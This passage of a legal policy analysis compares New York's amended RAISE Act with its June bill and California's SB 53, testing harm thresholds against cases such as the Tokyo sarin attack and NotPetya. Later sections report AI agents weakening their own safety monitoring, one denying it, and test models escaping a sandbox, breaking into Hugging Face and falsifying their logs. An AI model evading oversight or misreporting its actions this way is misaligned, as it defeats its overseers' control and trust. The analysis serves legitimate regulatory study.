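This section checks each case against the severity threshold, the pathway and the causal link, and then against the amended law's exclusions. Every case assumes that both versions cover the developer, that the developer's own tests had shown the danger, and that the developer could have reduced it at a reasonable cost. Without the last two assumptions, the June bill's test for harm caused by another person would exclude most attacks.

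The amended law defines catastrophic risk, which is a danger rather than an event, so its column in the table shows whether each event is the kind of harm the definition describes.

| Case | Critical harm (June bill) | Harm within catastrophic risk (amended law) | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical attack, planned with a model's expert help, kills 60 people and seriously injures 20 | No | Yes | 80 casualties fall between the two thresholds |
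| Three chemical attacks by one group, weeks apart, with 40 casualties each | Yes | Probably not | Single incident |
| An agent steals $1.2 billion in 24,000 thefts over several months | Yes | Probably not | Single incident |
| A model breaks into a company by itself, causing $100 million of repairs and a $2 billion fall in the share price | Unclear | No | Lost share value |
| A model running a tunnel's ventilation alone negligently lets 120 people die | Probably | Probably not | The crime is not on the new list |
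| A group kills 150 people with a weapon recipe that a model repeated from a public website | Doubtful | No | Public information |

### Attacks with a chemical weapon

The two definitions give different results in the first case only because of the number of casualties. Eighty is below the June bill's threshold of one hundred, so the state would lose under that bill whatever the model had done. Eighty is above the amended law's threshold of fifty, but that law also requires the model's help to be expert-level. Advice on making the agent would meet that requirement, while a list of the busiest train lines would not.

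Few real attacks would kill sixty people and seriously injure only twenty. On 20 March 1995, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) counts 12 people dead, 54 severely injured and 980 moderately affected, or four and a half severe injuries for every death. At that ratio, an attack that killed sixty people would severely injure about 270 more and would meet both thresholds. To meet only the lower threshold, it would have to kill most of the people it harmed, for instance in a sealed room.

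The Tokyo attack is a better test. It involved no AI, but if a frontier model had given the sect expert help without which the attack would have failed, the 66 dead and severely injured would have met the amended law's threshold but not the June bill's. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the largest terrorist attack on civilians with a military nerve agent in modern times. By Byers's count, the attack would not have been a critical harm.

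A wider reading of "serious injury" would change that result. Sugiyama and colleagues report 13 deaths and 6,226 injuries reported to the police, and they surveyed survivors' health every year from 2000 to 2009. In the first year 431 people answered, and 60 to 70 percent of respondents reported blurred vision, a share that hardly changed over the decade. New York's Penal Law treats lasting impairment as serious, so the state could argue that more than 250 of these people should be counted. That evidence would be open to challenge because the symptoms were self-reported, only 12 percent of survivors were in the study, and people who still felt ill had more reason to attend the checkups. Earlier studies had also found that most victims' symptoms disappeared within a month. A developer counting casualties in the first week would have counted about 66, even if a court accepted a higher number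 years later.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticized the threshold, which New York later copied, as arbitrary, ambiguous and "too high a standard to meet". The Tokyo figures give this criticism some support, because the worst attack of its kind passed fifty by only about fifteen people. But the amended definition covers the harm a model could foreseeably contribute to, which may be much greater than the harm in any past attack. Byers notes that the sarin on the trains was only 35 percent pure, although the sect's chemist had shown that he could make it at 90 percent. A developer whose model could have raised the purity to 90 percent would have had to plan for far more than 66 casualties.

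### Harm spread over several incidents

Three attacks with forty casualties each would cause 120 casualties in total. Under the June bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, the state could add them together if the release of the same model had materially enabled all three attacks. Under the amended law, no single attack would have enough casualties, so the result would depend on whether the three attacks counted as one incident.

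Professionals who count attacks do not agree on how to divide them into events. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) used a database that defines an event as an attack on a single target in a single city on a single day. The database lists the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three events but the 1995 sarin attack on five Tokyo subway trains as one. Insurers of the World Trade Center argued in court for years over whether the two plane strikes were one occurrence or two. After trials in 2004, some insurers owed money for one occurrence and others for two, depending on the wording of their policies.

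Timing would probably decide most cases under the amended law. The state would have a good argument that attacks on three stations in the same morning were one incident. If the group struck weeks apart, the developer would have the better argument that the attacks were separate incidents, because the California legislators who wrote the definition removed the words that would have covered a campaign.

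In June 1994, nine months before its Tokyo attack, Aum Shinrikyo also released sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 660, according to Sugiyama and colleagues. If one model had made both attacks possible, the June 2025 bill would have let the state add Matsumoto's eight deaths to Tokyo's 66 casualties, so 26 serious injuries among the 660 would have brought the total to a hundred. The amended law wouldn't let the state combine the attacks, but Tokyo alone would be enough to meet its definition.

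A series of smaller attacks could still matter under the amended law. If three attacks had caused forty casualties each, that would be strong evidence that a fourth, on a busier day, could cause more than fifty. The model would then very likely pose a catastrophic risk, even though none of the three attacks had passed that threshold.

Thefts raise the same problem. Suppose an unsupervised agent takes $50,000 from each of 24,000 business accounts over several months. Both versions cover theft by an unsupervised agent, but only the June bill clearly lets the state add up the losses, which total $1.2 billion. The state could also add them up under the amended law if the agent instead broke into one payment processor and emptied all the accounts in a night.

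The state could also cite *People v. Cox* (1941), a criminal case in which New York's highest court held that prosecutors could treat repeated thefts from the same owner under one plan as a single larceny. That rule would help if all the money belonged to one bank, but much less if it belonged to 24,000 companies. It also concerns how to charge a crime rather than what counts as an incident, so a judge could well reject the comparison.

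### Cyberattacks and lost share value

A model might break into a listed company without human help, causing $100 million in repair costs and a $2 billion fall in the share price. This conduct fits a pathway to critical harm in both versions, so the result depends on which losses count. The repair costs alone are far below the threshold in both. The June bill leaves open whether the fall in the share price counts, while the amending bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, excludes it.

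Excluding falls in share prices makes practical sense because they can reverse quickly. Clauset and colleagues point out that share prices fell right after the London bombings of July 2005 and recovered the next day. Under a law that counted such falls, the same event could cross the line one day and not the next. But the exclusion also leaves out lasting falls that reflect real damage to a business.

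NotPetya shows how much the type of loss can matter. This self-copying malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) attributes it to Russian military intelligence and puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk lost another $300 million. The White House has estimated total losses at about $10 billion.

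Much of that money was lost business, not broken equipment. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the disruption spread from the companies it hit to their customers and amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. At that rate, an attack that cost its direct victims $300 million in profits would cost $1.2 billion in all. The state would have a fair chance of counting the whole sum under the June bill, but under the amended law it would struggle to argue that a customer's missed sales were a loss of property. NotPetya itself probably destroyed enough computers and data to pass a billion dollars under either definition.

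Despite the size of the loss, NotPetya would not have qualified, because it fits none of the pathways. People wrote and released it, and although it then spread without them, it was an ordinary program rather than an AI model. Even if the officers had used a frontier model to write every line, it would have remained a human attack assisted by a model, which both definitions exclude. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, would have covered such an AI-assisted attack. After the later amendments, the law would not cover it, even though the White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

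A modern version might use an agent that chooses its own targets. If the agent ran on a small model whose code a frontier model had written, only the June bill could cover the attack. Frontier models need far more computing power than an office laptop has, so malware that copies itself between machines would more plausibly carry a small model. The amended law could apply if a frontier model directed the attack from a data center, unless a court treated launching the attack as meaningful human intervention.

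### Crimes that the new list omits

Suppose a model runs the ventilation of a road tunnel with no operator on duty. A truck catches fire, the model misreads smoke sensors that any competent operator would have understood, and 120 people die. A human operator who made the same mistake could be guilty of criminally negligent homicide, so the deaths would probably count as a critical harm under the June bill.

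Under the amended law, the state would have to fit the case into murder, assault, extortion or theft, and only assault could apply. New York's assault statute covers criminal negligence only if the injury comes from a deadly weapon or a dangerous instrument, and it would be a stretch to call a ventilation system either one. The state would have a much stronger case if the logs showed that the model had recognized the smoke and carried on, because that would look like recklessness, which is enough for assault in New York. Two tunnel cases with the same death toll could therefore be treated differently, depending on whether the model failed to notice the danger or disregarded it.

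The control pathway would help the state only if the model had refused an operator's order, such as one to switch the fans to full power.

### Recipes that are already public

In the last case, a model repeats a weapon recipe from a website, and a group uses it to kill 150 people. Under the June bill, the dispute would be about causation. The developer would argue that the model was not a substantial factor because the group could have found the same page with a search engine. That argument is strong, but it would be weaker if the group had searched for months without success.

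The amended law excludes a publicly available recipe, and the developer doesn't have to show that the group would have found it. The exclusion would not protect the developer if its model also worked out why the group's first batch had failed, because help with that sort of problem is rarely on a public website. Aum Shinrikyo had a similar problem in 1995. It already had a chemist who could make good sarin, but the sarin it used in its attack was impure.

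### How many more attacks the lower threshold covers

Records of past terrorist attacks allow a rough estimate of how many more attacks reach fifty casualties than reach a hundred. Clauset and colleagues studied 10,878 attacks between 1968 and 2006 that killed or injured at least one person. They found that large attacks follow a power law, which means that the number of attacks with x casualties is proportional to x^(-a) for some fixed exponent a. The number with at least x casualties is then proportional to x^(-(a-1)), so attacks with fifty or more casualties outnumber those with a hundred or more by a factor of (100/50)^(a-1), or 2^(a-1).

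For deaths and injuries together, the exponent was 2.48, so halving the threshold from 100 casualties to 50 multiplies the number of qualifying attacks by 2^1.48, or about 2.8. Using the exact thresholds of 51 and 100 lowers the ratio to about 2.7. The curve was fitted to the 478 attacks with at least 47 casualties. It implies that about 420 of them had more than 50 casualties and about 155 had 100 or more, or roughly eleven a year compared with four.

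The ratio changes with the kind of attack.

| Attacks in the data | Exponent | Attacks of 50 or more for each attack of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All, by deaths and injuries | 2.48 | 2.8 |
| All, by deaths alone | 2.38 | 2.6 |
| In the 30 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states | 2.02 | 2.0 |
| With chemical or biological weapons | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to the weapons pathway but also the least reliable. It is based on 19 attacks, and Clauset and colleagues say that the database's casualty figure for Tokyo, the largest of them, is too high. Explosives and firearms account for 87 percent of all the attacks in the database, and neither version of the law counts either as a qualifying weapon. The ratio of 2.8 therefore mostly reflects bombings and shootings that the RAISE Act would not cover unless a model carried them out by itself.

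The database counts every injury, while both laws count only serious ones. This matters because serious injuries are not always the same share of the total. In Tokyo, the dead and severely injured were little more than one percent of those who sought medical help. If the share were constant, counting every injury would make no difference. At a fifth, for example, the thresholds would correspond to 250 and 500 casualties, and one would still be twice the other.

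Statisticians have also questioned the power law itself. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, got nearly the same exponent for deaths, 2.4, from 13,274 deadly attacks, but could not rule out two other curves that fit about equally well. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that participants in the discussion of that paper doubted the method's assumption that attacks are independent. These objections matter more for forecasts of another 11 September than for the ratio between attacks that reach fifty deaths and those that reach a hundred, because the data include hundreds of attacks in that range and any curve that fits them will give a similar answer.

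A more serious limitation is that no comparable record exists for disasters that AI helps to cause. If models made attacks deadlier, a larger share of those above fifty would also be above a hundred, and the lower threshold would add less than the historical figures suggest. The lower threshold probably covers 1.4 to 2.8 times as many single attacks as the higher one, with the lower end more likely for chemical and biological weapons.

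### What the amended law adds and drops

The amended law adds single disasters with between 51 and 99 casualties, provided that they involve a qualifying weapon, a listed crime, a cyberattack or a loss of control. It also adds larger disasters in which a model evades control without doing anything that would be a crime if a person did it. It no longer covers campaigns made up of smaller attacks, most deaths from a model's negligence, or attacks in which the model only repeated public information. For casualties, the amendments probably expand coverage overall, because most planning concerns a single large attack and the lower threshold applies to such attacks.

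The amended law covers fewer financial losses. The threshold is still a billion dollars, but thefts spread over months, the fall in share value and probably customers' lost profits no longer count toward it. The only real addition is the control pathway, which covers a loss only if it comes from a single incident. NotPetya falls outside both definitions because people launched it. If "serious injury" has its narrow meaning, the Tokyo attack falls outside the original definition but inside the amended one.

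## What must a developer do because of the definition, before and after the change?

Under both versions of the RAISE Act, a developer breaks the law by neglecting duties that refer to the definition, not merely because its model contributed to a disaster. The amended law drops the June bill's duty to hold back a dangerous model. Its safeguards depend largely on the developer's written promises, and most of its reporting duties begin only after someone has been harmed.

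### From a protocol to a framework

Under the June bill, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. In the New York State Senate's printed text, the protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", including security against sophisticated attackers, and explain in detail how the developer would test for that risk. The developer had to consider whether someone could modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets, and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It also had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm".

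The amended law requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The text printed by the New York State Senate lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased model weights. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

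A court applying the June bill could have asked whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. Under the amended law, it would mainly ask whether the developer described its safeguards fully and truthfully and then followed that description. New York copied these provisions from SB 53, which staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee read the same way, writing that it set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they dealt with catastrophic risks.

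Both states' laws require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks only in a loose sense, although *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper that compares the leading AI companies' danger thresholds, describes them as requiring mitigation. The amended law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" such risks, so a document with no mitigations would probably not qualify, but one with weak mitigations would. Suppose a company's filter blocks 60 percent of requests for help with nerve agents, while its competitors' filters block 99 percent. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have argued that the filter was not an appropriate safeguard. Under the amended law, the company would be in violation only if its framework had promised something better or if it had misled the public about the filter.

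The June bill also counted most internal use of a model as deployment, so a company would have needed a protocol and safeguards before using an unreleased model to do its accounts. Under the amended law, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to someone else. The framework must still explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the systems that oversee it. A large frontier developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

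The June bill did not require such regular reports, which could tell the state about models that the public has never seen. Their weakness is that the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that a company has a reason to skip assessments, or make them less rigorous, if its duty to report depends on having made them. The framework partly addresses this, because a company must describe how it assesses internal risks and can be fined for not following that description.

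### The ban on releasing a dangerous model

The June bill also prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer judged the risk itself and didn't need official approval for a release, but the attorney general could then sue for a fine or ask a court to order the developer to withdraw the model. The amended law drops both the ban and the power to seek such an order. Other New York law lets the attorney general seek orders against repeated illegality, but releasing a dangerous model no longer violates the act in itself.

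The first argument against the ban is that the bill put no number on "unreasonable". Suppose a developer believes that a new model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, and the model might easily save more lives than that by speeding up medical research. But nobody has the data to show that the chance is one in 10,000 rather than one in 100, which would raise the expected toll to ten deaths a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends that companies base their misuse thresholds on expected harm, and that they estimate separately the harm people could do without AI and the harm that AI adds. This would make a developer's reasoning easier to check, but the probabilities would still be judgments.

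Hindsight makes the problem worse. If the attack happens, a judge will consider the developer's estimate of one in 10,000 with the victims in mind, and a danger that was hard to see beforehand may look obvious. Careful testing might not protect the developer either, because the records that show it took the risk seriously also show that it knew about the risk.

Courts are supposed to judge conduct by what a person knew or should have known at the time, as they do with surgeons and carmakers. The ban also applied from the moment of release, so the state could have brought a case before any attack, when nobody had the benefit of hindsight. These points weaken the hindsight objection, but a company deciding whether to release a model would still have had to guess what a judge would later think reasonable.

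The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over "rigid technical requirements or pre-deployment approvals", and it argues that this choice leaves room for experiment. The June bill had neither, so the argument fits a licensing system better than it fits New York's ban.

Supporters of the ban can reply that without it, the threshold only decides what a company has to write down. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent and that users can often get past its filters. Under the amended law, the company can publish a summary of these results and release the model the same day, as long as its framework allows it. If the company promised in its framework not to release such a model, the state can fine it for breaking the promise. But the company can also change the framework, and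 then has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if they came close to certain danger levels. KQED cites the finding in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

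Disclosure can still discourage a company from releasing a dangerous model. The amended law leaves other legal duties in place, so victims of an attack could sue the company for negligence and use its published assessment as evidence. The same risk gives its lawyers a reason to make the published summary as bland as the law allows.

### Which incidents a developer must report

Both versions require developers to tell the state about certain events within 72 hours, but they describe those events very differently.

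| Kind of event | Safety incident (June bill) | Critical safety incident (amended law) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Any known critical harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized |
| Model weights | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorized access or escape | Unauthorized access, modification or removal, if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A model acting on its own | Behavior other than at a user's request | Loss of control, if it causes death or bodily injury |
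| Safeguards | Critical failure of any technical or administrative control | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Unauthorized use | Any unauthorized use of a frontier model | Not listed |
| Further condition | Except for critical harm itself, the event must provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" | None |

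Under the June bill, a developer had to report a listed event if it showed that a critical harm had become more likely, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the amended act, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena point out, and only deception by a model can be reportable without actual harm.

The definition of catastrophic risk affects fewer reports than the definition of critical harm did, because a single injury, such as a broken arm, is enough to make a loss of control or a theft of weights reportable. The fifty-person threshold matters only for reports of deception or of harm from a catastrophic risk. The amended law requires every frontier developer to report, not just the large ones, although only large ones face fines for failing to.

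Arnold and Llerena object that the amended law makes developers answer hard questions before they report an incident. A developer may need an investigation to learn whether a model deceived it or how much an event raises the risk of catastrophe, but a report is supposed to start that investigation. The June bill had a milder form of the same problem, since a developer still had to decide whether the evidence showed an increased risk. Jack Clark of Anthropic also expected that bill's definition of a safety incident to produce needless reports.

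### A theft of weights

Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights from a company's servers, and nobody is hurt. The thieves can then run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot switch it off.

Under the June bill, theft of a model's weights was a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. It almost certainly would have if the company's tests had found that the model could help with a biological weapon once its safeguards were gone. If the model was years old and performed poorly on such tests, the company could reasonably have decided that it had nothing to report.

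Under the amended law, the company would not have to report either theft. No death or injury has resulted, no catastrophic risk has materialized, and the thieves are people, so no model has deceived its developer. The company might have to report if the model had copied its own weights out of the company while hiding the copying, because that could count as deception.

The company would have to report if it learned that the thieves had later used the model to injure somebody. By then the police would have lost months in which they might have found the stolen copy. The company might never connect the injury with the theft, since it cannot monitor a model running on somebody else's computers. New York's data-breach law would not require a report of the theft either, because it covers personal information. The amended law requires the framework to cover security for unreleased weights, but the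 state would struggle to enforce the framework if it never learned of the theft.

Arnold and Llerena recommend that developers report the theft of a model even when it has caused no harm, and this case supports their recommendation. A report need only contain the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use of a model, so filing one would take the company little work. New York could probably require such reports without new legislation, because the amended law allows the state's new office to consider additional reporting requirements by rule.

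### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. One agent later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them among its most severe.

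Two entries on the June bill's list could apply. The agents arguably did something no user had requested, and weakening a monitoring system could be a critical failure of a technical control. OpenAI could answer that the agents misread their instructions rather than acting without any. The events would also have to show an increased risk of critical harm. Developers rely on monitoring to notice when a model does something dangerous, and a model that weakens it without being told to might do the same during a more harmful act. The state's argument that OpenAI had to report both cases would have been the stronger one.

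The amended law's deception category is harder to satisfy. The agents weakened monitoring during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke such behavior. But the law requires the model to use deception *to* subvert the monitoring. In the case with the denial, the agent seems to have weakened the system first and given a false account afterwards. The state could argue that the denial helped keep the monitoring weak, while the company could argue that the deception came too late to count. The case without a denial would probably not qualify unless the agent had hidden its actions in some other way.

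The state would also have to show that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A coding task that went wrong inside the company is weak evidence of that. A cautious developer might report the case with the denial anyway, but another could decide in good faith that it did not have to.

### SB 53's first year

California has used the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same four kinds of critical safety incident since 1 January 2026, so its experience is the best available guide to how New York's law will work.

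Some companies wrote the definition into their frameworks. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2025), published a framework just before the law that quoted the main part of the definition but not the exclusions that follow it. The framework let xAI's models answer some otherwise restricted questions if the information was easy to find online, which resembles the law's exclusion for public information. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time in a test of whether it lies under pressure.

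A model that lied 45 percent of the time would pass the second limit, which shows how much freedom the law leaves to companies. Neither limit refers to fifty people or a billion dollars. In June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that no longer quotes the definition and instead uses terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI, such as "systemic risk". The new framework's sections on risk do not repeat the two limits.

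Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The state can penalize a company only for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, and a company can still withdraw a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. Anthropic seems content with the definition itself, since the federal legislation it proposed in June recommends one in line with California's (Anthropic, 2026).

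The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as US and European deadlines approached. But it concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

The public accusations so far have concerned companies' own promises. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework, but that OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards against misbehaving models that the framework required at that level. In September, the same group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, according to Forlini's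 *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). Although these are only allegations, they show that outsiders can use a published framework to hold a company to its commitments. They also support a prediction in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to check compliance.

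The main test of the reporting duty came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had told them to. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

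KQED explained this by reporting that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, not whether they would deceive the company. Arnold and Llerena also thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion. They were less sure that the models had used deception, and doubted most that the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk, since it cost little money and injured nobody.

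The evidence of deception has since grown stronger. According to Mission Local, an independent report published in late August found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The risk condition is also more open to argument than it first appears, because it concerns possible future harm rather than damage already done. The law lists a cyberattack by an unsupervised model as one way a catastrophe could happen, and here a model had carried out such an attack against a real company. The state could have argued that this met the risk condition. It would have had an easier case under the June bill's looser test, because the models had acted outside their instructions and the controls meant to contain them had failed.

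A spokesperson for the emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the text, and a state office would learn little from most reports of minor breaches. But this breach was not minor, and the public learned of it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Mission Local reported that the law also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorized access by agents at Anthropic and Meta.

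Nobody outside the government can say how many incidents companies have reported. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports through a confidential portal (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), and the public cannot obtain their contents through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

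The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, to ask California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues 2026) defends SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later laws, but also concludes that California must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

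## Where does New York's law still differ from California's?

New York's law differs from California's mainly in how the state learns of a problem and what it can do next. New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, its four kinds of reportable incident, and its tests for which companies the law covers.

| | New York (amended law) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
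| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives the reports | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Registration | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | None |
| Fees | Large frontier developers pay the office's costs | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation |
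| Safety framework | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks | Describes how the developer "approaches" risks |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Not in the act | Yes |
| Yearly state review of who is covered | Not required | Yes |

### Seventy-two hours or fifteen days

California gives developers fifteen days to report an incident after they discover it. Under the text the New York State Senate printed, New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has happened or learn facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.

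Suppose engineers find on a Monday morning that a model has secretly altered the system that monitors it, and the company needs ten days to work out how dangerous the change was. If Monday's evidence already points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the New York report is due on Thursday morning, and the company can amend it later. In California, the company could finish its investigation and still have five days left to report.

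Both laws give a developer only 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's shorter 72-hour deadline therefore mostly affects incidents in which nobody is in immediate danger, such as a model deceiving its developer. A company that has to report to New York within 72 hours will probably send the report to California at the same time, although California allows longer.

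California's law will have been in force for a year when New York's starts. Illinois's law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. It is slightly unclear how New York's law treats events that happen just before it starts. If a company begins investigating an event in late December and concludes on 3 January that it was a critical safety incident, the state could argue that the 72-hour reporting period began on 3 January. The company would answer that the law did not apply when the event happened.

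### The regulator, its register and its fees

In California, AI developers report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, they report to the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours and charges them for the cost of supervision. The amended law applies both requirements to the AI developers it covers.

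A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. Morrison Foerster notes that California's SB 53 has no equivalent filing. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, three contacts and owners. A private company must name everyone who holds five percent or more, or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must name only holders of fifty percent or more.

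The filing requirement resembles a license, but the law gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or about $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. The attorney general might also treat the missing statement as a violation that carries the larger fines.

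Large developers also pay for the office in "pro rata shares", but the law does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, an equal split would cost each company $1 million, the same as the maximum fine for a first violation. A split by revenue would put most of the bill on the largest companies. Funding the office this way protects it from some budget cuts, but a handful of companies pay the entire cost of their own regulator.

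DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January to register. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) found that the portal was behind a login and that the state had not said who had registered. The office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, became deputy director for the RAISE Act in September. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that within weeks or months, more staff would join the department's existing technology and cybersecurity specialists.

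On the day the portal opened, Governor Hochul announced a state research center that will independently test frontier AI systems and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The center will also help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*), which could give the office expertise it would struggle to hire. But the amended law doesn't require developers to hand over models for testing, so the center will have to work with models that are publicly available or that companies choose to share.

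### Fines and frameworks

In both states, only the attorney general can seek the main fines, and only from large frontier developers. A company that committed five violations could owe up to $13 million in New York and $5 million in California. New York's law does not specify whether a later violation must be of the same kind as the first, or whether a court must have already ruled on the first. It sets a daily rate for a missing disclosure statement but not for the main fines, which suggests that a report filed a month late counts as one violation rather than thirty.

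A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.006 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. Neither state's fines alone would change a large company's decision to release a model, so the publicity of a lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

Attorney General Letitia James's new enforcement unit, ASSET, will bring these cases in New York. Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, and hiring was under way in November, according to EconoTimes. The RAISE Act will be only part of the unit's work. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among the unit's subjects.

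Both laws require frameworks covering the same ten subjects, but New York's adds the words "in detail", though Morrison Foerster describes the required frameworks as identical. A company that wrote only that it consults outside experts where appropriate might satisfy California's law, because it would have described an approach. In New York, the attorney general could call the same framework noncompliant because it does not explain which experts the company consults, at what stage, or what it does with their advice. Most companies will presumably publish one framework for both states, so Californians should benefit from the stricter wording too.

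### What California has and New York lacks

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents if they warn the authorities, or their own managers, of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The RAISE Act has neither protection.

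New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, narrows the gap because it already covers employees of private companies. It protects those who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It is broader than SB 53 in that it is not limited to safety staff. However, employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to the government, and the statute does not require an anonymous channel, so an engineer who fears being identified is better off in California.

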